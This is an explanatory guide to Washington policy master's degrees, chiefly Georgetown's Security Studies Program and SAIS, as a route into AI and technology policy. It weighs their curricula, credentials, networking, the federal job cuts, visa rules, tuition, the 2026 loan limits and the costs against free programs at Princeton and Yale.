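# Washington policy master's degrees as a way into AI and technology policy

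## What is a Washington policy master's, and who recommends one for AI policy?

A policy master's is a one- or two-year graduate degree in public policy, international relations or security studies that prepares people for policy jobs. Several universities in and around Washington, DC, offer these degrees close to the federal offices where many of their graduates hope to work. Career advisers often suggest them to people who want to work in AI policy, which covers how governments and other institutions develop, use and regulate artificial intelligence. The two mentioned most often are the MA in Security Studies from Georgetown University's Security Studies Program (SSP) and the MA in International Relations from the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies (SAIS).

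### Who makes federal AI policy

Several institutions in Washington share responsibility for AI. *The US AI policy landscape* (November 2025), from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, is a useful guide to the main ones. The White House sets priorities, and departments and agencies carry them out. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, controls which advanced AI chips American companies may sell abroad. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluates what American and foreign AI systems can do. The Defense Department (the Department of War, under a September 2025 executive order) funds and deploys autonomous weapons.

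Congress writes the laws and sets the budget, and its committee staff do much of the detailed work on bills. Think tanks are research organizations that supply officials with ideas. They have no legal authority, but new administrations often recruit from them. AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have policy jobs.

A degree in security is more relevant to AI policy than it may seem. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* (2026) lists Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and the intelligence community as the relevant agencies. Three of the five deal mainly with defense, diplomacy or intelligence, and Commerce is included partly because it runs the chip export controls aimed at China.

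### Practitioner-oriented and academic degrees

The name of a policy master's degree is only a loose guide to what it teaches. A Master of Public Policy (MPP) or Master of Public Administration (MPA) usually leans towards domestic policy and requires more economics, statistics and management. Degrees in security studies or international affairs, such as the Master of International Affairs (MIA), focus on international issues and cover more history and military matters. Among these, international relations degrees tend to be broader and more academic than security studies degrees. Chris Blattman, a professor at the University of Chicago's policy school, has written: "I honestly don't know the difference between an MPA, MPP and MIA."

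The remark appears in *US Policy Master's Degrees*, a two-part guide from about 2023 on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement. The guide puts more weight on how practical a degree is than on its title. An academic degree prepares students to do research by teaching theory and research methods. A practitioner-oriented program teaches the work of a policy office, such as writing memos, and its lighter course load leaves time for internships and jobs. In Washington, most of the teachers work part-time and also hold policy jobs.

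Harvard's Kennedy School trains practitioners, while its Department of Government trains scholars in formal theory and quantitative methods. According to the guide, scholarly degrees do not usually lead straight into Washington jobs, so an applicant who looks only for the words "international relations" could end up in the wrong program.

A typical full-time program lasts two academic years, with a summer internship between them. Core courses fill much of the first year. The second year has electives and often a "capstone", a group project on a problem posed by an outside client.

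### Georgetown's Security Studies Program

SSP has about 400 students. Roughly 150 start each fall and 50 each spring, according to Georgetown University's *Master of Arts in Security Studies*, and many have already worked in the military, intelligence or defense contracting. The program offers about 80 courses a semester. Georgetown says most classes meet in the evening, while the career guides say all of them do. This schedule lets students hold a job.

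The degree takes 36 credits, or twelve courses. Georgetown University's *Curriculum* divides them as follows:

- Two foundation courses in the first semester, one on the theory and practice of security and one on strategy, policy and military operations.
- Four courses in a concentration, one of them a set core course.
- Three distribution courses: one on the security of a world region, one on economics and security, one on technology and security.
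- Three electives, which the program has to approve.

Full-time students in Georgetown University's Security Studies Program (SSP) take three courses a semester and usually finish the master's in two years. Part-time students take two and have up to three years. At least eight of the twelve courses must come from SSP, according to the university bulletin, *Security Studies MA*. In the final semester, all students take a written exam on national and international security problems, which lasts three hours according to the program and four according to the bulletin.

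SSP has six concentrations: intelligence, international security, military operations, terrorism and substate violence, US national security policy, and technology and security. Someone headed for AI policy would most naturally pick technology and security. Its courses range from theories that grew out of a technology, such as nuclear deterrence, to data science and hands-on cybersecurity, according to Georgetown University's *Concentrations*. That description does not mention AI by name, but Georgetown University's *Summer School Graduate Courses* lists a summer 2024 SSP course on artificial intelligence and national security, which begins with what AI is and how the underlying technology works. 80,000 Hours' *US policy master's degrees*, whose program details date from about 2023–24, also lists courses on global catastrophic risks, biotechnology and security, nuclear weapons policy and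 the Chinese military.

An SSP student could spend up to about 24 of the degree's 36 credits on technology, with twelve in the concentration, three in the technology requirement and nine in electives. The other twelve go to the foundation courses and the regional and economic requirements, where a course on China could still be useful for AI policy. SSP is a security degree with a good deal of room to study AI, but its requirements don't include training in machine learning, and a student without a technical background should not expect to gain one from the program.

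Georgetown also houses the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research organization in the School of Foreign Service, which also runs SSP. The subjects listed in CSET's hiring notice *Research Analysts* include frontier AI systems, military uses of new technology (including Chinese AI development), and the overlap of AI and cybersecurity. In mid-2026 CSET was advertising two research assistant jobs for current Georgetown master's students, one on how people work with AI-enabled and autonomous military systems and the other doing analysis for a project called ATLAS.

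A job like that would let a student work in an AI policy research group before graduating, which is one of the main reasons advisers give for choosing Georgetown. But SSP has 400 students, and the two openings were open to master's students across the university. SSP also has some assistant posts of its own, which Georgetown University's *Admissions and Tuition* describes as limited in number and capped at 20 hours a week.

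### SAIS and the Georgetown MPP

As of 2023–24, applicants to the MA in International Relations at SAIS needed a B- or better in separate college courses in introductory microeconomics and macroeconomics. 80,000 Hours calls this requirement an exception among international affairs programs. Focus areas at the time included international economics and finance, development, security and statecraft, and technology and culture.

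SAIS also had a larger and more international class. Each cohort had about 345 students, and 44% came from outside the United States, compared with 15% at SSP. SAIS students were slightly younger, averaging 25 years old with two years of work experience, compared with 26 and four years at SSP. Because most federal jobs require US citizenship, a smaller share of SAIS students probably go on to become federal officials. The international mix could help students who want to work abroad or in an international organization.

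Georgetown's MPP is in a different school, the McCourt School of Public Policy. It took 48 credits in 2023–24, a third more coursework than SSP over the same two years. MPP programs tend to prefer applicants with some economics, statistics or calculus, and then teach more of it. That suits someone who studied history and wants to be able to read a regulatory cost estimate, but an MPP student with a degree in applied mathematics, quoted in the guide, found the core classes "pretty redundant".

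The McCourt degree also appealed to foreign students because the government classed it as a science and technology degree. Under the rules at the time, this allowed them to work for three years after graduation instead of one.

George Washington University, American University, George Mason University and the University of Maryland offer similar degrees in the Washington area and are less selective than Georgetown or SAIS.

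### Where the advice comes from

The advice to take such a degree for AI policy predates most of the jobs it is now meant to lead to. Niel Bowerman published 80,000 Hours' *Working in US AI policy* in January 2019, according to 80,000 Hours' *Topic archive*. The current version, revised in July 2023, recommends three kinds of degree without choosing among them: a law degree from a top school, a master's in security studies, public policy or international relations from one of the top six policy schools, or a master's in machine learning from a leading computer science department.

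In 2019 someone asked on the EA Forum, in a post titled *What type of Master's is best for AI policy work*, whether security studies, international relations, public policy or machine learning was the best choice. A public policy graduate of King's College London, who had written a dissertation on AI policy, offered to take questions. When asked whether the degree had led to anything that would have been out of reach without it, the graduate, who had since joined the UK Civil Service, said no. One British case is weak evidence about Washington, but it is an early sign that even people with the degree could doubt its value.

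*US Policy Master's Degrees*, the Forum guide from about 2023, gives a much fuller answer. It draws on its writers' several years of policy work in Washington, background reading, and conversations with more than two dozen policy professionals. For readers interested in technology and security policy, its second part ranks SSP first and SAIS second. It recommends SSP for its location, reputation, practical focus, relevant courses, few compulsory classes, campus research jobs and compatibility with work.

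80,000 Hours then published its own version, with the same ranking in almost the same words. It states at the end of the page that it adapted the text from a separate policy master's guide, and the sentences, tables and survey figures match the Forum's. Both versions cite the same two dozen or so conversations, so they should count as a single recommendation.

The writers also seem to have known SSP better than its rivals. They report knowing at least six SSP students who had negotiated for more financial aid, and they describe two of those negotiations in detail, but they offer nothing comparable for SAIS. This familiarity may explain part of SSP's lead, though it doesn't make the ranking wrong. The writers are fairly open about the limits of their advice. They were more confident in recommending schools than particular programs, and the policy professionals who reviewed the text disagreed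 about how to weigh a prestigious school elsewhere against a location in Washington.

The main outside evidence for the ranking is a 2018 survey by the TRIP project (Teaching, Research and International Policy). It asked professors of international relations at American universities to name the five best master's programs in the world for a student who wants a policy career. Of these professors, 61% named Georgetown, 49% Harvard, 48% Johns Hopkins, 29% George Washington and 21% American University.

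The survey asked academics, but applicants need to know what employers in policy think. *US Policy Master's Degrees* acknowledges this, and argues that professors probably give too much weight to academic strengths and so favor Harvard, Princeton and Columbia. If so, Georgetown's standing with employers would be even higher than 61% suggests. But this is a guess about the direction of the error, and the guide has no survey of employers to check it against.

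A second problem is that the published figures are for whole universities. Georgetown has several master's degrees in international affairs, so the 61% is not specific to SSP. The guide nonetheless credits SSP with first place on "surveys", although the only other ranking it discusses, the *US News & World Report* list of public affairs programs, put Georgetown's McCourt School joint twelfth. The guide largely discounts that list because it too relies on academics. The TRIP result is decent evidence that Georgetown and Johns Hopkins were well regarded by people who teach the subject, but it cannot show whether SSP or SAIS is better for someone going into AI policy in 2026.

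80,000 Hours still recommends policy master's degrees, but with less emphasis and detail than before. In a November 2025 article, it advises people who expect the most important AI decisions within three to five years to prefer "shorter or part-time master's programs" to law degrees and PhDs. In its 2026 career review, it calls policy master's degrees "particularly useful in DC" but says that a job showing real knowledge of AI is often worth more than a generic policy background. The review lists company jobs, technical degrees, research, courses and fellowships as ways to gain AI credentials, but not policy master's degrees. Neither the article's main text nor the review names a school.

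## What does the degree add to a career in AI policy?

Advisers say a policy master's can give graduates a credential, contacts, knowledge of how government works, access to internships reserved for graduate students, and a way out of an unrelated career. The evidence is strongest for the credential, at least for think tanks and federal agencies, though other graduate degrees seem to work about as well. The evidence for the other four benefits is mostly testimony from people who took the degrees or recommend them. Much of the advice also assumes that the federal government is hiring, which has been a poor assumption since 2025.

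### Which employers want a graduate degree

Most federal agencies rank their jobs on the General Schedule, which runs from GS-1 to GS-15. According to 80,000 Hours, a bachelor's degree qualifies someone for GS-5, a master's or law degree for GS-9 and a PhD for GS-11. Relevant work experience can often replace the degree, so someone with several years of it may reach GS-9 without a master's. The master's is therefore worth most to someone with little experience, who can start at GS-9 instead of GS-5.

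80,000 Hours also used federal personnel data to work out what degrees people at each grade held. Its figures date from about 2023 or earlier:

| Grade | Bachelor's only | Master's or equivalent | PhD or equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS-9 | 30.2% | 13.3% | 0.5% |
| GS-11 | 34.3% | 19.9% | 1.4% |
| GS-13 | 39.5% | 26.9% | 7.8% |
| GS-15 | 42.5% | 31.7% | 14.2% |

The share of federal employees with a master's degree more than doubles between GS-9 and GS-15, but people with only a bachelor's are still the largest group at GS-15. These data cover all kinds of federal work, and graduate degrees are much more common in some policy offices. At the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees agency spending, almost 90% of employees had one.

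Older think tanks tend to employ a larger share of scholars with PhDs. *The Ideas Industry*, a 2017 book by the political scientist Daniel Drezner, whom 80,000 Hours quotes, puts the share at 53% for think tanks founded before 1960, 23% for those founded between 1960 and 1980, and 13% for those founded later. Older think tanks tend to work like universities without students, while many newer ones exist to push an agenda and put less weight on academic training. These figures cover PhDs, so they are only indirect evidence about the value of a master's. At many think tanks, though, a master's plus several years of policy experience counts as roughly equal to a PhD.

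CSET, Georgetown's technology policy center, is a newer institution, but it still requires a graduate degree for its senior researchers. Its job notice *Research or Senior Fellow* (2025) sought someone to lead its work on frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose systems. Every applicant needed a master's, law degree or PhD in a relevant field. The more junior of the two posts also required at least three years of research and policy analysis, and both posts required comfort with interpreting technical machine learning research. An SSP graduate could meet the degree requirement, but would need to get the experience and most of the technical knowledge elsewhere. This is one notice from one employer, so it doesn't show what AI policy jobs generally require.

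Of the major policy employers, Congress cares least about credentials, according to 80,000 Hours, though committees care more about degrees than members' personal offices do. This is probably partly because members of Congress hire their own staff and can decide what counts, while the General Schedule ties grades to education in the executive branch. Competition for the jobs is still fierce. 80,000 Hours also points out that people often move between Congress, agencies and think tanks, so a staffer without a graduate degree may not run into the requirement until they try to leave.

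### Did the degree cause the career?

80,000 Hours suggests looking up the education of senior policymakers you admire, who will probably have graduate degrees. It warns in a footnote that this doesn't show the degree made them successful. People with ability, money and supportive parents are more likely to get a graduate degree and also more likely to do well without one.

Another problem with the federal figures is that many agency employees take a master's after they are hired, often at the agency's expense. Some of the 31.7% at GS-15 may therefore have earned the degree because their careers were going well. Data on who holds which degree can't separate these people from those who needed a master's to get in.

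The graduate outcome figures that schools use to advertise their programs don't show how much the degree itself helped. Many SSP students already have security experience, and 80,000 Hours estimates that more than 80% work or intern while studying. If most of a class has security jobs after graduation, some of those students had the jobs before they enrolled. A better test would compare the careers of similar applicants who did and didn't take the degree, but 80,000 Hours cites no such study.

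The closest thing to a comparison is a guess by the King's College London graduate from the 2019 Forum thread that the master's had probably put them one pay grade higher in the UK Civil Service. The graduate credited experience gained during the degree and having time to apply for more jobs. The American system offers a similar head start through GS-9. The graduate was happy with the choice, partly because it had kept research and think-tank work open, but later learned that the Civil Service will sometimes pay for an employee's master's.

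Shaan Shaikh was already working at a Washington think tank, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, and needed a master's to move up as a researcher. After graduating from SAIS, Shaikh wrote in *Should you pursue an MA degree in International Relations?* (2024) that this requirement was a "costly, gatekeeping norm" that harms the policy community. Shaikh thought the degree showed commitment to the field and "some (minimal) level of competence", and still considered meeting the requirement an acceptable reason to go, though not one of the best.

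A master's degree can help someone's career even if the education itself adds little, because an employer may refuse to promote anyone without one. That is a good reason to get the degree if the job someone wants has such a requirement, and a much better reason than having noticed that successful people tend to have degrees.

### Contacts, and how much easy admission matters

Employers fill many policy jobs through people they trust, without advertising them. This is the main reason 80,000 Hours ranks networking among the most valuable benefits of a master's. At the big Washington schools, most teachers and many students have policy jobs, and thousands of alumni work in the federal government and think tanks. Any of them might tell a student about an opening or recommend the student for it. One reviewer of the guide, who worked on biosecurity, learned from classmates and teachers which institutions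 were well regarded and had openings for someone at their career stage. The reviewer found this hard to learn from public sources.

Shaikh's experience at SAIS supports part of this. The teachers included a former acting Treasury secretary, a former undersecretary of defense, a CIA analyst, three think-tank researchers and six traditional academics. Shaikh found many classmates impressive, and many of them went on to jobs in government and the policy community.

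Even so, Shaikh believes some people overestimate the value of the networking. The top international relations schools admit a much larger share of applicants than the best law, business and medical schools or PhD programs, and Shaikh thinks their students are less impressive on average.

80,000 Hours agrees that admission is fairly easy, but lists this as an advantage. It had heard of acceptance rates of about 50% each at SSP and SAIS, and over 80% for many policy degrees at American University. These figures are hearsay from about 2023. They came from admissions staff and online research, because most of the schools don't publish reliable rates.

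If the admission rates are roughly right, the degree is less valuable as a credential as well as for its network. One reviewer quoted in the guide argues that employers treat university admissions as a "scouting agency for top talent", but a program that admits half its applicants does little to identify top talent. The applicants may be a strong group to begin with (SSP's admitted students had an average undergraduate grade of 3.65 out of 4), and some employers may be impressed by Georgetown's name without knowing how easy the master's is to get into. But a more selective program would probably be better for someone who wants a degree mainly as proof of exceptional ability.

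I would not take easy admission as a strong argument against the contacts themselves.

Classmates don't need to be brilliant to hear about job openings, such as those in the Commerce Department's chip export office. Shaikh's point is a stronger reason to doubt that classmates will be running departments in twenty years.

According to the guide, four of the five most common schools among White House staff in 2011 were in the Washington area, as were four of the top five among congressional staff with graduate degrees in 2019. This is weak evidence that studying in Washington helps people get jobs through networking, because people who want to work there often choose to study there, the schools are large, and the White House count seems to have mixed undergraduate and graduate degrees.

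### Knowledge, internships and changing fields

Students learn Washington's vocabulary, including its acronyms and the historical examples that officials use as shorthand. They learn how Congress passes a budget, how agencies divide up their work and who can block a decision. They also learn about a particular subject. For AI policy, 80,000 Hours gives the example of how export controls on chips work and how they might affect Chinese AI development.

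80,000 Hours admits that people can learn some of this alone, but argues that outsiders don't know what they are missing and that reports rarely cover the personalities and informal alliances behind a policy. That seems right, although a junior job in Congress would teach many of the same things. How much the classes add depends on what the student already knows. Shaikh valued a course on Congress taught by a Senate staffer with more than twenty years' experience, but had to repeat international relations theory and international trade after taking both in college. A computer science graduate would probably find more of the curriculum new.

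Many agencies, contractors, think tanks and congressional offices take only graduate students as interns or strongly prefer them, according to the 80,000 Hours guide. One Washington student got two internships during the degree, and both hiring managers were pleased to have a graduate student and interested in finding more. For someone without policy experience, access to these internships may be the most useful part of enrolling, because it leads to the work history that later employers ask for. Someone who already has a policy job gains much less. The guide's claim predates the federal cuts, so applicants should check which internships still exist.

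The "career reset" is for people who have spent several years in another field. 80,000 Hours says that employers care less about unrelated earlier work after graduate school, and that for some people further into their careers, a master's may be the only way to move into policy immediately. Shaikh counts this among the good reasons to go, and has known people who used the degree to leave consulting and public relations. But Shaikh also calls it dangerous for anyone who has never worked in policy. The people who most need a reset often know least about whether they would like the new career. Both sources recommend working first, 80,000 Hours for one to three years and Shaikh for two to four.

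### What the federal job cuts changed

The federal government lost more than a tenth of its workforce in 2025. GAO, Congress's auditor, reports in *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026) that nearly 378,000 people left 22 major agencies that year, while the agencies hired about 127,000. The losses ranged from about 1% at Homeland Security to over 45% at the Education Department. The Office of Personnel Management's *Workforce Changes* data page shows a total fall of 258,108 employees between January 20, 2025 and September 2026, with some Defense Department data still incomplete.

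Federal hiring has partly recovered. *The Federal Government Has Hired One Food Inspector This Year* (Haddad, 2026) uses OPM's records to compare January through August 2026 with the same months in 2015–2024. Agencies made about 76,000 permanent hires, compared with the usual 112,000, though late records will probably raise the 2026 total to about 82,000. The monthly pace has risen since May. Of the two dozen agencies that normally do most of the hiring, only NASA and the Justice Department were back to their usual level, and neither is on 80,000 Hours' list of agencies for AI policy.

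The government has also closed one of the main routes from a master's into a federal career. Jimmy Carter created the Presidential Management Fellowship in 1977 to give people with advanced degrees a two-year job with training and a path to a permanent post. President Trump ordered its end in February 2025. The Office of Personnel Management's (OPM's) *Pathways Presidential Management Fellows Program* (2025) abolished it that August and required the last fellows, fewer than 650, to move into permanent jobs or leave by July 1, 2026. OPM argued that agencies could recruit people with advanced degrees through their other programs.

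Applicants should ignore older advice that still treats the fellowship as a benefit of the degree. Shaikh named it first among the government fellowships that make a master's worthwhile, and 80,000 Hours used it as an example of a career goal to put in an application essay.

OPM is also trying to make degrees matter less in the jobs that remain. In April 2026 it dropped degree requirements for federal IT jobs and told managers to use skills tests (OPM, *Merit Matters*). It is reviewing more than 600 job classifications in the same way and expects the review to take over a year (Bloomberg Law, *Trump Team Scraps College Degrees for Hundreds of Federal Jobs*, 2026).

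A master's can still help a federal applicant. Nextgov/FCW's *OPM cuts degree requirements for government tech jobs in new standards* (2026) reported that education remains one way to show competence under the new IT standards. OPM's *Elimination of Time in Grade* (2026) also confirms that candidates can use education to qualify for a grade where the job's standard allows it. Applicants with a master's therefore keep their head start at GS-9 for now, but it depends on rules that OPM wants to loosen.

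New recruitment efforts favor young and technical people. *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that OPM wants at least 33% of outside hires to be early in their careers. That could help people straight out of college as much as new master's graduates. The two-year US Tech Force had taken on about 500 people by November, but they were engineers (Robles, 2026, *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks*).

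For federal work, the degree is probably worth less in late 2026 than it was when 80,000 Hours wrote its guide. Its value at think tanks is harder to judge. They may still want graduate degrees, but new graduates now have to compete with former officials who have both the degree and years of experience. Some of the alumni and part-time teachers who were meant to be students' contacts inside government have presumably left too.

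### Foreign nationals

For foreign nationals, a US graduate degree is often the most practical way to live and work legally in Washington for a few years. Most come on an F-1 student visa. 80,000 Hours says they can work only on campus during their first two semesters, which makes a research job at a university center especially useful. After graduating, they can work for up to a year through the Optional Practical Training (OPT) program. Graduates of degrees that the government classes as STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) can apply for another 24 months. The Council of Graduate Schools' *Status of International Graduate Students in the United States* (2026) describes the same limits, as of August 2026.

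Those extra two years are a good reason for a foreign student to choose a STEM-classified program, such as Georgetown's MPP in 2023–24, over a similar degree without that status. Applicants should ask the admissions office about the current classification, since university websites rarely mention it. They should also check which employers could hire them, since most federal jobs require citizenship and CSET's fellow notice excluded anyone who needed the university to sponsor a visa.

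In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security proposed charging $70,000 for a student's first period of OPT and $30,000 for each later one (*Optional Practical Training Fees*, 2026). The fees would total $100,000 for a graduate who used the STEM extension. The school would have to pay before it could recommend the student for OPT, according to Shen's *Comment on NPRM to Impose Fee on Optional Practical Training* (2026). Shen wrote the comment for the US Chamber of Commerce, which opposes the plan and argues that the department has no authority to charge such a fee. The proposal was not final when the Chamber commented on November 6. If it takes effect, many schools would probably pass the cost on to students or stop recommending them for OPT.

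A rule issued in July 2026 would have added another restriction by admitting students for a fixed period of up to four years and making them apply to the government for more time, including for OPT. A federal judge struck it down on November 16, before it took effect, but the government can still appeal, according to UW–Madison's *Update on the Duration of Status rule change* (2026).

A student who starts a two-year degree in fall 2027 won't need post-graduation OPT until 2029. Anyone whose plan depends on working in Washington afterwards should ask each school what it would do if the fee became law, and have a backup plan outside the United States.

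## What does it cost, and does part-time study change the sum?

Tuition for Georgetown's SSP degree is $99,288 at 2026–27 rates, and a student who leaves a job to enroll may lose more than that in pay. Part-time study doesn't lower the tuition, because Georgetown charges by the credit, but it can let a student keep earning, which in most cases saves more than a scholarship would.

### Tuition and scholarships

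SSP charges $2,758 a credit for 36 credits, which comes to $99,288, according to Georgetown University. Georgetown's *Financial Aid* lists the same degree at $95,472 at 2025–26 rates, so the price rose 4% in a year. Another 4% rise would add about $2,000 to a full-time student's second-year bill.

Georgetown's MPP is cheaper per credit but costs more overall. Georgetown University's *Tuition, Fees, and Financial Aid* lists a rate of $2,601 per credit for 2026–27, or $124,848 for the 48 credits. University health insurance adds $4,450 a year, although students with other suitable cover, such as an employer's plan, can opt out.

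SAIS charged $119,900 for its two-year MA in 2023–24, according to 80,000 Hours. If its tuition has risen by about 12% since then, as SSP's has, the degree would now cost around $135,000, though applicants can check the current rate with the school. The less selective Washington universities were cheaper in 2023–24. George Washington charged $79,800 for its security policy degree, and American charged about $75,000 for its Master of Public Administration.

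Georgetown says about 30% of the incoming SSP class has received a merit scholarship, usually worth 12.5% to 40% of tuition, or roughly $12,400 to $39,700 at current prices. The top of the usual range was 50% on the 2025–26 page, so the awards may have become less generous.

Applicants can negotiate these awards. 80,000 Hours describes an SSP student who got an offer raised from 25% to 40% of tuition by sending the program admission letters from Johns Hopkins, Columbia, George Washington and several European universities. At today's prices the increase would be worth about $14,900. Another student was first offered nothing but got 12.5% after showing SSP cheaper offers from Oxford and Berkeley and meeting the director of admissions. 80,000 Hours doesn't report how many students asked without success, but it says schools don't withdraw an offer because of a polite request.

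Someone with experience of policy school admissions told 80,000 Hours that universities often have more aid per offer for students who start in the fall than for those who start in the spring.

A few awards are much larger. Shaikh had a scholarship for 55% of tuition at SAIS. As of about 2023, SAIS and Georgetown's School of Foreign Service had competitive public service fellowships that covered full tuition. The federal CyberCorps program, which Georgetown still advertises, pays for the cybersecurity degrees of students who agree to work in government cybersecurity afterwards. Agencies are hiring less than they used to, so applicants should find out what they would owe if they couldn't get such a job.

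### Borrowing since July 2026

Until July 1, 2026, graduate students could borrow the full cost of a degree from the federal government through a program called Grad PLUS. Congress has now closed it to new borrowers. Georgetown University's *Key Changes to Federal Student Loans Effective in July 2026* lists the new limits, which are $20,500 a year and $100,000 over a lifetime for ordinary graduate degrees, and $50,000 a year and $200,000 over a lifetime for "professional" degrees. Students who had already received a federal loan for their current program can keep using Grad PLUS for up to three years, as long as they stay enrolled in that program.

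The lower limit allows $41,000 in total for a two-year master's, according to the personal finance site Money (2026). Students would have to find the remaining $58,288 of SSP's tuition, or $83,848 of the MPP's, elsewhere, in addition to money for rent and food.

The annual borrowing limit for part-time students falls in proportion to their course load. A part-time SSP student takes two-thirds of a full load, so could probably borrow about $13,700 a year, which comes to the same $41,000 over three years. The tuition shortfall is also the same in total, but spread over three years it is about $19,400 a year instead of $29,100. A student with a salary may be able to cover that without a private loan.

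Policy degrees are unlikely to qualify for the higher loan limit. The Education Department had reserved it for eleven fields, including law and medicine, but on June 24 a federal court suspended part of the department's definition of a professional degree. Five days later the department published an interim list, Federal Student Aid's *Update to List of Professional Degree Programs Due to Court Order* (2026). NAICU's *Interim Guidance Issued on “Professional” Loans Under RISE Committee* (2026) counts 29 programs that the list treats as professional for now and 25 that it doesn't. Law is among the 29, but public policy, international relations and security studies are in neither group.

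Many other degrees are in the same position, which the law firm Thompson Coburn calls "purgatory" in its *Higher Education Litigation Summary* (2026). But under the part of the definition that survived the ruling, a professional degree generally leads to a licensed occupation, and policy work doesn't require a license. The court also left the loan limits and the end of Grad PLUS in place. It scheduled written arguments through December 4, so the list could still change. As of November 25, the limits were the same and the interim list was still in use, according to Farrington's *Your Degree Decides If You Can Borrow $20,500 Or $50,000 A Year*, so $20,500 is the safer figure for anyone applying now to plan on.

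Older advice about loans can be badly misleading. 80,000 Hours still tells readers to consider Grad PLUS before private loans, and even SSP's admissions page, which gives deadlines for 2027, mentions it as an option. New students who need more than $20,500 a year will mostly have to borrow from private lenders, who check credit and may want a cosigner.

Private loans also don't qualify for Public Service Loan Forgiveness, which cancels what remains of a borrower's federal loans after 120 monthly payments (about ten years) made while working full-time for the government or a qualifying nonprofit. A policy student could once pay for the whole degree with federal loans and hope to have much of the debt forgiven, but a new student can now borrow at most $41,000 in federal loans for a two-year degree.

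### Keeping a job while studying

SSP's evening classes let students work a normal office day. 80,000 Hours estimates that over 80% of students work or intern, but that figure includes part-time jobs and internships, so the share who earn a full salary must be smaller. At SAIS, according to the guide, most students work part-time but very few work full-time.

Shaikh was one of the few, and kept a full-time think-tank job to avoid debt. This was possible because the job was flexible. A SAIS student whose employer expects them at a desk all day would probably have trouble doing the same.

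Georgetown's MPP also has an evening version, which takes three years and costs the same per credit. Georgetown University's *Charting a New Career Path* profiles Drew Ambrogi, who started the full-time degree in fall 2024 after doing advocacy for gig workers. Through a visiting fellow at the school, he heard about a Google-sponsored fellowship at Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, and spent two semesters there working on AI and online speech. The group then offered him a full-time job as a policy manager, and he moved to the evening program to take it. His case shows how a student can start full-time, find a policy job through the school and then finish the degree at night. But the profile is the school's own publicity and Ambrogi already had relevant experience, so it isn't a guide to what most students can expect.

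An employer may also pay some of the tuition. About 90% of universities do this for their staff, according to 80,000 Hours, although the benefit is taxable above $5,250. A full-time job at CSET, which is part of Georgetown, could provide AI policy experience, a salary and a cheaper Georgetown degree. Defense contractors and consulting firms typically contributed $5,000 to $10,000 a year when the 80,000 Hours guide came out, but often required the employee to stay for several years.

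Working full-time while studying leaves little room for the internships that are one of the main reasons to enroll, and less time for reading or getting to know classmates. A Yale graduate quoted in the guide thought that full-time work would have hurt their learning, morale and relationships. Two more years in an unrelated job would pay for the degree but do little for a policy career. Someone already working on technology policy, however, gains experience that employers may value more than the classes.

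### A worked example

Suppose someone gives up a job paying $65,000 a year for the two years the degree takes. That salary may be a little high for someone without the degree, since College Factual's *Johns Hopkins University Master's in International Relations & National Security* lists an average of $69,687 for people who have it. Each $5,000 change in the assumed salary changes the two years' lost pay by $10,000.

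The table leaves out taxes, living costs, loan interest and summer earnings. The last column shows how long a raise of $15,000 a year would take to cover the cost.

| Route | Tuition | Lost pay | Stipend | Net cost | Years to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSP, no job, no aid | $99,288 | $130,000 | $0 | $229,288 | 15.3 |
| SSP, half-time job, no aid | $99,288 | $65,000 | $0 | $164,288 | 11.0 |
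| SSP, full-time job, no aid | $99,288 | $0 | $0 | $99,288 | 6.6 |
| SSP, full-time job, 40% aid | $59,573 | $0 | $0 | $59,573 | 4.0 |
| Princeton, no job | $0 | $130,000 | $70,000 | $60,000 | 4.0 |
| Yale, no job | $0 | $130,000 | $54,000 | $76,000 | 5.1 |

Keeping the job saves $130,000, more than three times as much as a 40% scholarship. Many students will fall between the first and third rows because they work part-time or take low-paid internships.

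80,000 Hours reports that congressional staff with a master's earn an average of $15,000 a year more than those with only an undergraduate degree. The degree probably doesn't cause the whole gap, because staff with a master's are likely to be older and more experienced on average, and more of them may work for committees, which care more about degrees. If the degree accounted for a third of the gap, or $5,000 a year, a student who gave up work and had no aid would need about 46 years to recover the cost, and one who kept a job and had 40% aid would need about 12.

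Figures for the wider federal workforce have a similar problem. In 2014, federal employees with a degree beyond a bachelor's had a median salary of $106,846, 19% more than those with a bachelor's. But the higher-paid group would include doctors, lawyers and scientists with PhDs as well as people with policy master's degrees.

Debt is a more immediate worry than the payback period for students who have to borrow. Shaikh cites *Wall Street Journal* data on 2015 and 2016 master's graduates in international relations and national security. Their median debt was 62% of annual income at George Mason, 82% at Georgetown, 91% at Johns Hopkins, 129% at Columbia and 197% at New York University. Someone who borrowed all of SSP's current tuition and then earned the $69,687 average would owe 142% of their annual income, and would need private loans for more than half of the debt.

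### Washington or a free degree elsewhere

Princeton and Yale charge their policy master's students no tuition. Sam Anschell, who worked in aid grantmaking, argues for such programs in *Policy school can be a really good deal*, a post from about 2025. According to Anschell, Princeton also gave students healthcare and $35,000 a year for living expenses, plus $850 a week in summer if they took an unpaid internship. Yale gave healthcare and up to $27,000 a year. Anschell wrote this after applying to policy schools but before attending one, so the post is better evidence about the funding than about what students get out of the degree.

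In the example, Princeton costs almost the same as SSP with a full-time job and a 40% scholarship. But most SSP students have no merit scholarship, and without one Princeton is about $39,000 cheaper, even for someone who could keep working in Washington. The costs would be equal at a salary of about $85,000, above which keeping the job and going to SSP is cheaper. Taxes would shift the comparison towards Princeton, because the lost salary would have been taxed, while the SSP student pays tuition largely from after-tax income.

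Chris Blattman, a University of Chicago professor, advises applicants choosing among Harvard, Chicago, Columbia and SAIS to go where they get the most funding. He thinks the schools differ little in quality, and that even Harvard's name isn't worth $50,000 to $100,000 of debt. Shaikh agrees. 80,000 Hours puts less weight on price because it thinks schools can differ a lot in how much they help a career. It particularly values being able to work in policy during the degree.

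Washington does have that advantage, but its cost depends on whether the student already has a good policy job there. Someone who does can keep it and study at night, which makes SSP fairly cheap, but they also need the school's contacts less. Someone without a policy job would benefit more from the contacts and internships, but may have to give up a salary elsewhere to get them, and could face a cost close to the full $229,288. That person would save about $169,000 by going to Princeton. Two years in Washington seem unlikely to be worth that much more than two years at Princeton with a summer internship in Washington between them.

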